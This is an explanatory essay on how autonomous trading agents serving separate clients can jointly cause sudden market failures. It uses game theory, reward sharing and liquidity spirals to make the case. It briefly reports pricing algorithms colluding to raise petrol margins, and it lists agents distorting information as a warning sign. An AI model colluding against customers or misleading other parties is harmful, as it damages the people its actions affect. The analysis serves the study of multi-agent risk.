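# Sudden failures among autonomous agents that serve different principals

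## Agents, principals and the kind of failure at issue

An emergent failure is a breakdown of a whole system that comes from the interaction of its parts and that testing each part alone would not reveal. For example, three investors who do not know one another each leave 600 shares of the same company with a trading program. As an ordinary safety rule, each investor has set the program to sell if the price drops 5 percent in a day. One morning bad news takes the price down 5 percent, and the three programs offer 1,800 shares within the same second. Buyers want only 1,500 shares in total at that moment, so 300 go unsold and the stock briefly has no buyers. This happens even though every program worked correctly and each client's rule was sensible.

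An agent here is a program that observes, decides and acts without a person approving each step, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can go wrong, uses "principal" in the same sense but tends to keep "agent" for more self-sufficient, goal-directed systems. Research on trading with language models also uses a narrower meaning. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with four parts, which take in market information, store past experience, reason about a decision and turn it into orders. The wider meaning suits this subject better because a two-line selling rule can exhaust a market's buyers as thoroughly as a language model can.

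An agent's objective is what its choices aim at, which may differ from what its principal wants. For example, a client may care about savings ten years from now, while the program only keeps today's loss under a limit.

### One sale through an order book

Many exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of the prices and amounts at which traders have offered to deal. Suppose the book looks like this when the three programs reach their limit:

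| Offer | Price ($) | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| To sell | 100.10 | 300 |
| To buy | 100.00 | 200 |
| To buy | 99.90 | 300 |
| To buy | 99.70 | 400 |
| To buy | 99.00 | 600 |

One program sends an order to sell 600 shares immediately at whatever price it can get. The exchange fills the order from the best price downwards: 200 shares at $100.00, 300 at $99.90 and 100 at $99.70. The client receives $59,940. The best remaining offer to buy is now $99.70, so the sale has had a price impact of 30 cents. Liquidity is the ability to trade a given amount quickly without moving the price much. This order book is liquid for someone selling 200 shares but much less so for someone selling 1,000, who would push the price down to $99.00.

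The second program then sells 300 shares at $99.70 and 300 at $99.00. The third sells 300 at $99.00 and then has no buyers left.

Many of the offers in a real book come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices, here 10 cents a share. They can also cancel these offers. If one market maker had posted the offers at $99.90 and $99.70 and cancelled both just before the first sale, the same 600 shares would have sold for $100.00 and $99.00, and the price would have fallen by a dollar instead of 30 cents. Liquidity withdrawal, in which market makers and other traders cancel or shrink their offers at the same time, can therefore do as much damage as heavy selling.

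The same book shows why an agent may do well to sell early even though every client would be better off if no agent sold. Suppose the price is just above the loss limit, and two agents with 600 shares each can either keep them or sell at once. An agent's payoff measures how well an outcome serves its objective. Here it is the dollar value of the client's holding at the end of the day.

| | B keeps | B sells |
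|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | A 60,000, B 60,000 | A 59,610, B 59,940 |
| **A sells** | A 59,940, B 59,610 | A 59,775, B 59,775 |

An agent that keeps its shares while the other sells gets $59,610, because the fall to $99.70 breaches its limit and forces it to sell into what remains of the book. If both sell at once, which order arrives first is random, so on average each gets the midpoint of the two prices.

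A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. This game has two in which each agent makes a definite choice. One is both agents keeping, since an agent that switched to selling would lose $60. The other is both selling, since an agent that switched to keeping would lose $165. Each client is $225 poorer when both agents sell than when both keep. Because selling costs an agent $60 if the other keeps and saves it $165 if the other sells, selling is the better choice on average once the chance of the other selling passes 60/225, or about 27 percent.

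### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify multi-agent failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective take actions that do not fit together. Members of a team that wins or loses together have the same objective in this sense, but two agents competing for a prize only one can win do not.

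One experiment showed that a shared objective is not enough. It paired a copy of GPT-3.5, by now an old model, trained on the American custom of pulling over to the right for an ambulance with another copy trained on an Indian custom of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The paper predicts that better communication will fix much of this, except where agents must decide in a split second, as they normally do in electronic trading. Still, miscoordination plays a fairly small part in the failures at issue, since agents that trade for different clients seldom share an objective in the strict sense. It matters mostly where one principal runs several agents.

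The central category is conflict, which Hammond and colleagues define as any case in which agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that they could have improved for at least one of them without making another worse off. The two sellers who each end up $225 poorer are in conflict, even though neither meant to harm the other. Making each agent more faithful to its own client would not help, and Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as agents become more capable.

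Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. The main market example is German petrol retailing, where the adoption of pricing algorithms raised margins by 28 percent in places with two competitors. Collusion of this kind harms customers slowly rather than causing a sudden collapse, so it is only marginally relevant here. But it complicates the remedies, because rival market makers could use the same channel to fix prices that they could use to promise one another to keep buying in a crisis.

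These categories do not cover everything. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that operate largely regardless of the agents' objectives. In their table of cases, the 2010 Flash Crash, a brief collapse of US share prices, falls under two of these factors and none of the three failure modes. The first factor is network effects, where a small change in a network's members or connections changes the behaviour of the whole. The second is destabilising dynamics, where systems that respond to one another set up feedback.

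### Different objectives, identical behaviour

Agents can have different objectives and still behave alike, or share an objective and behave differently. Agents have divergent objectives when they rank some joint outcomes differently, usually because each counts only its own principal's gain. Their behaviour is correlated when they depart from the correct action in the same direction at the same time. The GPT-3.5 drivers shared an objective but did opposite things. In an ordinary trade, the buyer and the seller have different objectives and do opposite things, which is what makes the market work. The three programs with the same selling rule behaved identically even though they served separate clients.

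The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body whose members trade in wholesale markets, gives a hypothetical market-making example in its review *AI in Trading* (2026). Two large dealers independently deploy agents to quote prices for corporate bonds, and each agent learns from the results of its own trades. The dealers are competitors, and neither knows the other's program. If the two strategies have a similar structure, both agents may react to the same signal by withdrawing their offers at the same time, which makes the price jump.

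One reason to expect such likeness is that few companies can afford to build the most capable AI models. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect many agents to run on a small number of similar ones, trained on overlapping data. Agents may also read the same news. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes how in April 2025 an account with just over 1,100 followers posted a false report of a pause in US tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 share index swung from a loss of 4.7 percent to a gain of 3.4 percent, before the White House denied the story. The AFM treats this as a case of trading models reacting in the same way at the same time, though the price swing alone cannot show how much of the buying came from programs rather than people.

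Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured the effect in a simulated market. A 9.2 percent price crash deepened to 17.3 percent when 400 agents running a model that sells when prices fall took part, with no attacker involved. The experimenters set up the 400 agents to behave alike, so the result shows how much similar behavior could deepen a crash but is little evidence of how alike agents in real markets are.

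Many sudden failures require agents that are alike but have divergent objectives. Because they are alike, they send many orders at once, and because their objectives diverge, each has less reason to hold its orders back. A single owner of all 1,800 shares would bear the whole loss from the fall in price, and so would have good reason to spread the sale over the day. Three separate owners each bear only a third of that loss. If their agents had followed different rules, one might have been buying while another sold. But a software fault shared by one firm's agents can cause a collapse without any rivalry, and one very large seller can empty an order book without any imitators.

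Similarity between agents can even help. Hammond and colleagues describe how an agent facing a near-copy of itself can reason that the copy will choose as it does. In the game above, that leaves only the outcomes in which both agents do the same thing, and they earn more if both keep than if both sell. But the agent has to know that it faces a copy and reason from that fact, and an agent that follows a fixed selling rule does neither.

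### How far such agents are in use in 2026

Trading firms describe their use of AI as limited. According to FMSB, they mostly use AI in small modules of larger trading systems, for instance to forecast prices or estimate how easily a bond will sell. Human traders supervise the systems and can intervene, and FMSB knows of no generative AI (models that produce text or other new content) in direct trading. AFM likewise found that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread in April 2026. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a Bank of England speech given in June, says that trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but it cites FMSB's review for this, so it is not independent evidence.

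Later reports give a similar picture. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that three of the best-known hedge funds are extending their use of AI in research and operations. The traders in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), published in November, thought that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while, though they have an obvious interest in thinking so. Elsewhere in finance, firms already use agentic AI to detect fraud and serve customers, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

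FMSB uses "full autonomy" to mean operation without human supervision or intervention, and there is hardly any by that standard. But FMSB also writes that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. A program that sends thousands of orders an hour while a trader watches a screen is an agent in the sense used here, because nobody approves each step. Markets have been full of such agents for years. Agents that run on a language model and choose their own strategy remain rare at trading firms.

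Retail brokers have gone further. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began to let customers connect their own AI agents to a trading account. Robinhood (2026) reported that by late September more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account a day, but some of these uses are requests for market data, so the number of trades must be smaller. The company then announced agents built into its own app. Each can spend only the money in a dedicated account. By default, the customer must approve every trade, but the customer can turn this requirement off at any time. Doing so makes the assistant an agent in the full sense.

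Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that users would choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Robinhood is also making one OpenAI model free until the end of the year, which may draw many customers to that model. This is the combination described above, in which very few models make decisions for a great many principals with separate interests.

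Smaller ventures already let agents trade without a person involved in each trade. DXRG, a nonbank firm, told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, about a 21-day deployment that began in February 2026. The deployment had 3,505 funded accounts, with one agent for each participating wallet, and the owners wrote their strategies in ordinary language.

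Breeden said that consumers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, with humans carrying out the transactions, but that technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate that step too. This would matter for bank deposits as well as shopping. Hammond and colleagues point out that assistants that compare products and switch between them for their users could move customers quickly enough to cause a run on deposits, even if each assistant were only finding its user a better account.

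## Deciding whether the agents share an objective

The right remedy for a failure among agents depends on whether they share an objective. If they do, a better plan or more communication can prevent the failure. Agents with different objectives may each understand the situation perfectly and still make it worse, as the two sellers did.

An analyst can first check whether all the agents receive the same payoff in every joint outcome. If they do not, the analyst can then check whether a single function still accounts for all their incentives, because agents with such a function behave in some ways as if they had one goal.

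Both steps need a table of what each agent gets from each combination of choices. The entries should reflect the agent's own objective, not its principal's hopes. An analyst can find that objective in the agent's reward function, instructions or selling rule. In practice the table has to be simplified to a few typical agents with two or three choices each, such as holding, selling or cancelling offers. Filling it in twice, once for a calm day and once for a crash, is useful because payoffs that agree on a calm day may not agree in a crash.

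### Equal payoffs in every outcome

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, call a game common-payoff when all players receive the same payoff as one another in each outcome. The units don't matter. If one agent keeps 70 percent of a fund's profit and another keeps 30 percent, both do best when the profit is highest, and dividing each agent's payoff by its share gives the same number.

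Economists have studied the common-payoff case since the 1950s as team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information. Two agents of one fund would be such a team if one watched bond prices, the other watched share prices, and both aimed only to maximise the fund's total profit. They would have to work out what to tell each other and which rule each should follow. Computer scientists use a similar model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). In it, several agents act step by step, each sees only part of the situation, and a designer writes all their strategies in advance to serve one objective.

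Agents in a common-payoff game have no conflicting interests. Because they all receive the same payoff, none can gain by deviating from the outcome where that payoff is highest, so that outcome is always a Nash equilibrium. But the agents may not find it. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis choosing between two groups of passengers. Each taxi earns 2 if they pick up different groups and 1 if they go to the same group. If both run the same program, and it chooses a group by tossing a fair coin, they earn 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because the other is equally likely to go to either group. To earn 2 every time, they need a rule that sends them to different groups, for instance by number plate.

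*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes cooperative, competitive and mixed settings. Agents in a cooperative setting have a common reward, while in a competitive setting one agent's gain is another's loss. Mixed settings have elements of both. Agents that trade for different clients are nearly always in a mixed setting, so the analysis usually must continue to the second step.

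### One function behind different payoffs

In a potential game, a single function φ, the potential, tracks every agent's gain from changing its own choice alone. If agent *i* switches while all the others stay put, then

change in *i*'s payoff = change in φ.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who set out the theory of these games in 1996, gave a test that does not require guessing the function φ. Two agents take turns changing their choices while everyone else's stay fixed. The first agent switches, then the second, then the first switches back, then the second switches back. Each switch brings a gain or loss to the agent that made it. The game is a potential game exactly when these four gains and losses add up to zero for every such cycle, because the cycle ends where it began and φ must return to its starting value.

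The prisoner's dilemma passes the test. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| Choices (A, B) | Who switched | Change in that agent's payoff | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | (start) | | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | A | 3 to 5: +2 | 2 |
| Defect, defect | B | 0 to 1: +1 | 3 |
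| Cooperate, defect | A | 1 to 0: −1 | 2 |
| Cooperate, cooperate | B | 5 to 3: −2 | 0 |

The changes add up to zero, and the running total gives the potential, φ. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) explain in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* that a potential game has the same equilibria as a game in which every player receives φ. The two agents therefore act as if they had one objective, but that objective is highest at mutual defection, where each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation.

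The two sellers are in much the same position. If we start with both keeping their shares, the four changes are −60, +165, −165 and +60, which again add up to zero. The potential is 0 when both keep their shares, −60 when one sells and 105 when both sell, so it is highest at the outcome where each client loses $225. This matters if the situation recurs. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2015), in slides also titled *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, consider agents that revise their choices one at a time and usually pick the better option. In a potential game, as mistakes become rare, such agents spend almost all their time where the potential is highest.

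Any game between two agents in identical positions with two choices each passes the test, whatever the payoffs, so passing is not evidence that the agents will do well.

The players in matching pennies do not share an objective. Each shows heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the coins match, and B wins 1 from A if they do not. From heads-heads, B gains 2 by switching to tails. A then gains 2 by switching to tails as well, B gains 2 by going back to heads, and A gains 2 by following. No single function can match all four gains, because it would have to rise by 8 in total and still return to its starting value. A large seller that tries to hide when it will trade and a predatory trader that tries to guess are in roughly this position, since one of them always wants to change what it is doing.

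The number of cycles grows quickly. Ten agents with two choices each have 11,520, which a computer can check easily, but with three choices each they have more than 2.6 million. Sometimes the structure of the game makes checking them unnecessary. Congestion games, in which an agent's payoff depends on how many others use the same road or server, are always potential games. Agents choosing among trading venues would be playing a congestion game if they cared only about the queue at each venue. But according to the 2015 slides, only a few games in economics or engineering are potential games, so most realistic tables will probably fail at least slightly.

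### Splitting a game into three parts

A slight failure may not matter much, and the work of Candogan and colleagues provides a way to measure it. They proved that any game with a finite number of players and choices can be written as the sum of three parts in exactly one way.

The potential part contains the incentives that a single function can account for. The harmonic part contains the incentives that form cycles, as in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, which are purely harmonic games. A purely harmonic game almost never has an equilibrium in which each player makes a definite choice, but it always has one in which every player chooses at random with equal odds. The nonstrategic part contains the payoffs to an agent that depend only on the other agents' choices. It doesn't affect what an agent should do, so it doesn't change the equilibria, but it greatly affects how well off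 the agents are at equilibrium.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how large the nonstrategic part can be. If its partner cooperates, an agent gets 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, an average of 4. If its partner defects, it gets 0 or 1, an average of 0.5. These averages are the nonstrategic part, which depends only on the partner's choice. The potential part is the difference from the average. Cooperating gives an agent 1 less than the average if the partner cooperates and 0.5 less if the partner defects, while defecting gives it the same amounts more. There is no harmonic part. If the agents received only the potential part, each would get 0.5 from mutual defection and −1 from mutual cooperation, so it would be sensible for both to defect. The whole dilemma comes from the 3.5 points that each agent's defection takes from the other, which don't affect the defecting agent's own decision. The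 loss that a seller causes other holders by lowering the price is of the same kind.

Candogan and colleagues prove a general version of this. The nonstrategic part of any game can be changed so that the equilibria in which no agent randomizes are exactly the outcomes where no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. Two populations of agents can therefore have identical incentives and behave identically, yet get very different results. An analyst who knows only how the agents respond to one another cannot tell whether those results will be good or ruinous.

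An example from the slides has all three parts:

| | B: left | B: right |
|---|---|---|
| **A: up** | A 4, B 2 | A 1, B −2 |
| **A: down** | A −4, B 3 | A −1, B −3 |

Starting from up-left, if B moves first, the mover's payoff changes by −4, −2, +6 and +8. These changes add up to 8, as in matching pennies. But here A always prefers up and B always prefers left, so the agents settle on up-left immediately. In a game with two agents and two choices each, the harmonic part is the cycle sum spread evenly over the four steps, here 2 per step. Subtracting it leaves the potential part, −6, −4, +4 and +6, which adds up to zero. The circular incentives are as strong as in matching pennies, but the potential part is larger at every step, so it determines which choice each agent prefers.

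### How close is close enough

Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, turn this comparison into a number between 0 and 1:

potentialness = P / (P + H)

Here P is the size of the potential part and H is the size of the harmonic part. Each size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all switches. In the example above, P is √(36 + 16 + 16 + 36), or about 10.2, and H is √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4, so the potentialness is about 0.72. Matching pennies scores 0 and the prisoner's dilemma scores 1. The battle of the sexes, in which two players want to meet but prefer different places, scores 0.94 with the textbook payoffs that Bichler and colleagues used. With the slightly different payoffs in the slides by Candogan and colleagues, it is an exact potential game, so potentialness has to be calculated from the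 actual payoffs rather than inferred from the kind of game.

Bichler and colleagues tested what potentialness predicts by generating a million games with random payoffs for each combination of number of agents and number of choices. They sorted the games by potentialness and had agents learn to play them with a standard algorithm that gradually shifts towards choices that have produced high payoffs. The agents rarely settled into an equilibrium when potentialness was below about 0.4, and mostly did when it was above 0.6. Potentialness also predicted whether a game had an equilibrium in which each agent makes a definite choice. But the chance of settling still varied a good deal among games with similar potentialness.

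Results for auctions were similar. Potentialness was low in all-pay auctions, where every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins, and the algorithm failed to settle. Potentialness was higher in ordinary auctions, where only the winner pays, and the algorithm settled. When Bichler and colleagues made the bidders uncertain of one another's valuations, potentialness rose and the algorithm settled even in the all-pay auction. Trading agents seldom know one another's valuations, so a table that assumes they do may make a market look less predictable than it is.

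Two obstacles limit the measure's use on a real population. First, the matrices it requires grow exponentially with the number of agents, and the largest cases in the paper had three agents with twelve choices each and four agents with seven. For a market with hundreds of agents, an analyst would have to treat each group of similar agents as one player, which hides any conflict inside the group. Second, potentialness predicts whether agents will settle, but not whether the outcome will be good. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, gets a perfect score even though its equilibrium is bad for both players. A high score is useful mainly because the analyst then knows to examine the outcomes where the potential is highest. Candogan and colleagues show that this also works approximately for games that are close to potential games. If no payoff differs by more than $1 from that in a potential game,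 then at any equilibrium of the potential game, no agent in the real game can gain more than $2 by switching.

### Making objectives shared, and the limits

If the agents don't share an objective, the people who run them may be able to give them one. The simplest way is to have one owner, as when one person holds all 1,800 shares in the earlier example. This works only if the owner makes the total each agent's objective. A firm that scores each of its agents on that agent's own profit recreates the conflict. Rival firms also can't adopt common ownership without ending the competition between them.

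Separate principals can instead pool their agents' rewards. One difficulty with this is the credit-assignment problem in learning. Du and colleagues explain that a single reward for the whole team does not show which agent earned it, so an agent that did something useless or harmful may be rewarded as much as the one that did the work.

Sharing what a group produces can also weaken each member's incentive to contribute. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström considered members who divide everything they produce among themselves, while each bears the cost of an effort that nobody else can observe. He proved that, under fairly general conditions, no way of dividing the product makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium. Suppose ten principals split trading profits equally, and one of them could spend $300 on computing that would add $1,000 to the pool. The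 group would gain $700, but this principal would get back only $100, so it does not spend the money. To give all ten the full incentive to make such investments, the pool would have to pay each of them $1,000 for every $1,000 added, or $10,000 in total. An outsider can make up the difference, for instance by collecting fees in advance, or can withhold everyone's pay if the total misses a target.

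The result depends on the private cost. The problem goes away if the pool can verify the computing bill and pay it, or if a single owner pays the bill and receives the profit. The result also assumes that members count only their own payoff. Foss (2011) objects that economic models of this type neglect how members of a well-functioning team are motivated to achieve a common goal. The objection may be stronger for software than for people, because a designer can make the team's total payoff an agent's objective. But the agent's principal has a reason to change the objective back if doing so would be profitable.

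Enforceable transfers are a third way. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma an agent that defects on a cooperator has to pay it 3. The defector then ends up with 2 and the cooperator with 3. An agent now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 3 instead of 1 against a defector. The agents' objectives still diverge, since they rank the two outcomes in which only one of them defects differently, but the divergence no longer does harm. For this to work, someone has to establish who defected and make them pay. Both are hard in a market crash, because thousands of sellers each contribute a little to the fall, many for good reasons, and those who owe compensation may have just lost the money to pay it.

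### How much sharing is enough

Full sharing is often unnecessary. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, worked out how much is needed in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that cooperates pays a cost *c* and gives its partner a benefit *b*. The agents belong to teams that share rewards, and each meets a teammate with probability ν (the Greek letter nu). Cooperating with a teammate gains the agent half of the joint surplus, (*b* − *c*)/2. Cooperating with an outsider costs it *c*. An agent that must choose before it knows which of the two it will meet therefore does better to cooperate when

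ν(*b* − *c*)/2 ≥ (1 − ν)*c*, which simplifies to ν ≥ 2*c*/(*b* + *c*).

With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the threshold is one third. The same algebra applies when two agents with different principals pool a fixed fraction of every payoff and split the pool evenly, so they also need to pool one third.

That number depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents would have to pool four fifths of their payoffs before cooperation became the better choice against a cooperator. The share is higher because an agent gains more by defecting in this game, and the joint total falls only from 6 points to 5 when one agent defects. Anyone who proposes partial sharing for a real market would first have to estimate the gain from defecting and the joint loss it causes.

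Radke and colleagues also tested the threshold with 30 agents that learned from their rewards. By the formula, agents should have defected in 13 of 18 combinations of team size and benefit. When the benefit was only twice the cost, they cooperated with teammates and defected on outsiders, as predicted. But when it was five or ten times the cost, agents in every team structure earned about as much as a population that shared everything, although the formula favoured defection in seven of those twelve cases. The formula may account for part of this gap, because it leaves the cost of helping an outsider entirely with the agent, whereas in the experiment teammates shared that cost too. Correcting for this lowers the threshold to *c*/*b*, so that cooperation pays or at least breaks even in three of the seven cases. The correction does not explain the other four, or why agents that could see they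 were facing an outsider still cooperated. Since this extra cooperation came from how the agents learned and not from their incentives, it would be unwise to count on it in agents trained another way.

Sharing more of the reward can leave agents earning less. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) gave each agent a "credo", a set of weights on its own reward, its team's and that of the whole population. Six agents played Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, but only picking apples earns a reward. Fully selfish agents did worst, because too few cleaned. But agents that put 20 percent of the weight on their own reward and 80 percent on the population's earned 33 percent more than agents that shared everything. With full sharing, four agents typically cleaned and two picked, because the cleaners already earned plenty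 from the apples the others picked. With a little self-interest, two of the cleaners switched to picking, which was a better division of labour.

This finding is about learning, since the fully sharing agents had a common objective but failed to find the best way to serve it, probably because of the credit-assignment problem. It gives no reason to think that self-interest would help in a market run, where the problem is that each agent already has too much reason to look after itself. The 2023 paper also points out that "reward gifting", a common experimental technique in which agents reward one another for behaving well, creates the reward out of nothing. Real principals would have to fund these payments.

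### Same model, same developer, same employer

None of these is enough to establish a shared objective. A common model only makes similar behaviour likely. A chess program that plays against itself runs the same code on both sides, but one side's win is the other's loss. In Emmons and colleagues' mathematics, shared code or learned parameters make a game symmetric, but equal payoffs are a separate assumption. Two copies of a language model may both be instructed to get the best return for the client, but "the client" is a different person in each case, so their objectives diverge more as they follow the instruction more faithfully.

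Having the same developer is weak evidence that agents share an objective. The developer may want all its agents to avoid a crash, but customers set the goals for their own accounts, as Robinhood's customers do. A common employer is stronger evidence, because an employer can decide what its agents pursue. But the economist Groves noted that team theory has no incentive problem only because it assumes no conflict of interest. Members of real organisations may pursue goals quite different from the organisation's, particularly when its leaders lack the information to monitor them. The same can happen with software, when one department tunes its agents to meet a target in a way that leaves another department worse off.

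Results alone are poor evidence either way. The coin-tossing taxis share an objective and do badly, while some of the agents in the team experiments cooperated with outsiders whose rewards they did not share. Better signs that an assumption of shared objectives has failed are these:

- Two agents rank the same pair of joint outcomes in opposite order. One clear case is enough.
- An agent keeps making trades that add to its own account but cost the other agents more than it gains, even though it has the information to see this.
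- An agent holds back or distorts information that would help the others, when passing it on would cost nothing.
- An agent behaves differently after its operator changes how a pool is divided, say from equal shares to 70 and 30 percent. If the agent cared only about the total, the split would make no difference.
- The agents share profits, but each has its own loss limit or its own lender to satisfy.

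The last sign is easy to miss because it may have no effect for years. While prices are steady, such agents all gain from a larger pool and pass most tests of a shared objective. Once prices fall far enough to bring the agents close to their individual limits, each agent does better by selling before the others.

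## Tracing how liquidity disappears

When an agent sells because it has reached its limit, it lowers the price for everyone else, which can push the next agent to its limit. Market makers normally absorb such sales. If they stop, a modest fall can grow until hardly anyone offers to buy. This depends mainly on whether each round of selling moves the price less than the round before, which an analyst can judge by tracing the sales in order.

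### From one fall to the next

The chain begins with a shock, such as bad news or one very large order. The news can be false. Wang and Saxena recount how a fake press release in 2000 cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

Agents with automatic limits then sell. Some have a loss limit, like the three programs that sold after a 5 percent fall. Others limit volatility, the size of the swings in a portfolio's value. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models AI agents that manage people's savings, and half of them follow a volatility rule. Suppose a client has $60,000 in shares, $40,000 in cash and a volatility target of 12 percent a year. If measured volatility rises to 18 percent, the agent sells a third of the shares, worth $20,000. This serves the client by keeping the risk at the agreed level, but the sale also moves the price, which raises the volatility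 that every other agent measures.

The first buyers are usually market makers, who want to resell quickly. A market maker that buys 1,000 shares at $99.90 and resells them at $100.00 earns $100. If the price drops to $99.00 before it can resell, it loses $900, the profit from nine trades like the first. Market makers therefore cap their inventory, the number of shares they hold.

These caps can be small compared with trading volume. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every trade over four days in May 2010 in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 and was then worth about $50,000. The 16 most active short-term traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and nearly 200 smaller market makers never held more than 1,500. Together, these maximum holdings were worth less than $300 million, in a market where about 2.4 million contracts,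 worth some $120 billion, normally traded each day.

A market maker close to its cap offers a lower price, offers to buy less or stops buying. It has reasons to do so even before it reaches the cap, because sellers may know something it does not and faster traders may sell to it just before the price falls. Kirilenko and colleagues found that on ordinary days the fastest traders made 34 percent of the sales that took up the best existing offer to buy, but 55 percent in the last 100 contracts before that best price dropped. A slow market maker thus tends to buy just before the price falls. Nobody in the E-mini market had a duty to keep buying.

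With fewer offers to buy, price impact grows, as it did in the earlier order book when one market maker cancelled its offers. The next client's $20,000 sale now lowers the price more than it would have before, so more agents reach their limits and sell. Each departure also leaves the remaining market makers with more to buy, which gives them a stronger reason to leave. When two market makers share sales of 20 units instead of five, each must buy 10 units rather than 4.

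### When the buyers use borrowed money

Many traders who provide liquidity borrow to do it, which adds a second way for them to run out of capacity. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* starts from the margin, the part of a position that a trader must pay for with its own capital. The total margin on a trader's positions cannot exceed that capital.

Two liquidity spirals follow, and they reinforce each other. In a loss spiral, a falling price reduces the value of what traders hold, so they have less capital and must sell, which lowers the price again. In a margin spiral, the falling price makes lenders demand a larger margin on each share, so the same capital supports a smaller position.

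Lenders also act sensibly. In the model, they set the margin so that losses exceed it only rarely, say 1 percent of the time. A lender who knew that the price had fallen only because buyers were temporarily missing could lower the margin, since the price would probably recover. But lenders who see only the price cannot rule out that bad news caused the fall, and a big price move suggests that more big moves will follow.

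Brunnermeier and Pedersen give an example that shows how abrupt the result can be. The value of a share has fallen from $130 to $120, and customers want to sell 30 shares. Traders have $900 of capital. In a simplified version of the example, the margin per share is

2.326 × (10 + 0.3 × the price change from $130).

The number 2.326 comes from the normal distribution and keeps the chance of a loss larger than the margin at 1 percent. At $120 the margin is about $30, so the traders can buy roughly the 30 shares on offer, and the market stays liquid.

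Now suppose the traders lose $150 in some other business. Their remaining $750 covers the margin on only 25 shares at $120. A lower price doesn't bring in more buying, as it normally would, because at $110 the margin is $37 a share and the traders can afford only 20 shares. The liquid outcome no longer exists, and the price has to drop a long way before the market balances. Brunnermeier and Pedersen prove that under such conditions there is some level of capital at which any further loss, however small, makes liquidity drop in a single jump.

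The margin spiral does not apply to every population of agents. Retail agents like those at Robinhood, which can spend only the cash in their own accounts, have no lender to satisfy. They can still have loss limits, and they may sell to a market maker that borrows.

### Loop gain

Loop gain measures how strongly a fall feeds on itself. It is the further price fall caused by the selling that a one-unit price fall sets off. If the first fall is *F* and the loop gain is *g*, the selling after the first fall lowers the price by another *gF*. The selling after that lowers it by *g*²*F*, and so on:

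total fall = *F* + *gF* + *g*²*F* + *g*³*F* + …

Multiplying both sides by *g* gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting the second series from the first leaves *F* on the right, so

total fall = *F* / (1 − *g*).

This holds only if *g* is below 1, because otherwise the rounds do not shrink. Kohli derived the same formula and checked it by simulation. A gain of 0.5 doubled the first fall, and a gain of 0.95 multiplied it by almost 20.

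The gain is the number of units agents sell for each point the price falls, multiplied by the number of points each unit sold lowers the price. Suppose agents sell 2 units per point, and each unit lowers the price by 1/n points, where n is the number of active market makers. With five market makers, each unit lowers the price by 0.2 points, so the gain is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

| Active market makers | Price impact per unit | Loop gain | Multiplier | Total after a first fall of 10 points |
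|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | No limit | No limit |

The first market maker's departure adds 3.3 points to the total fall, and the second adds 10. After the third, the fall has no bound. Price impact, which traders can observe from day to day, rises much more gently. Someone who watched only trading costs would find a market with three market makers somewhat expensive, and could miss that one more departure would make it collapse.

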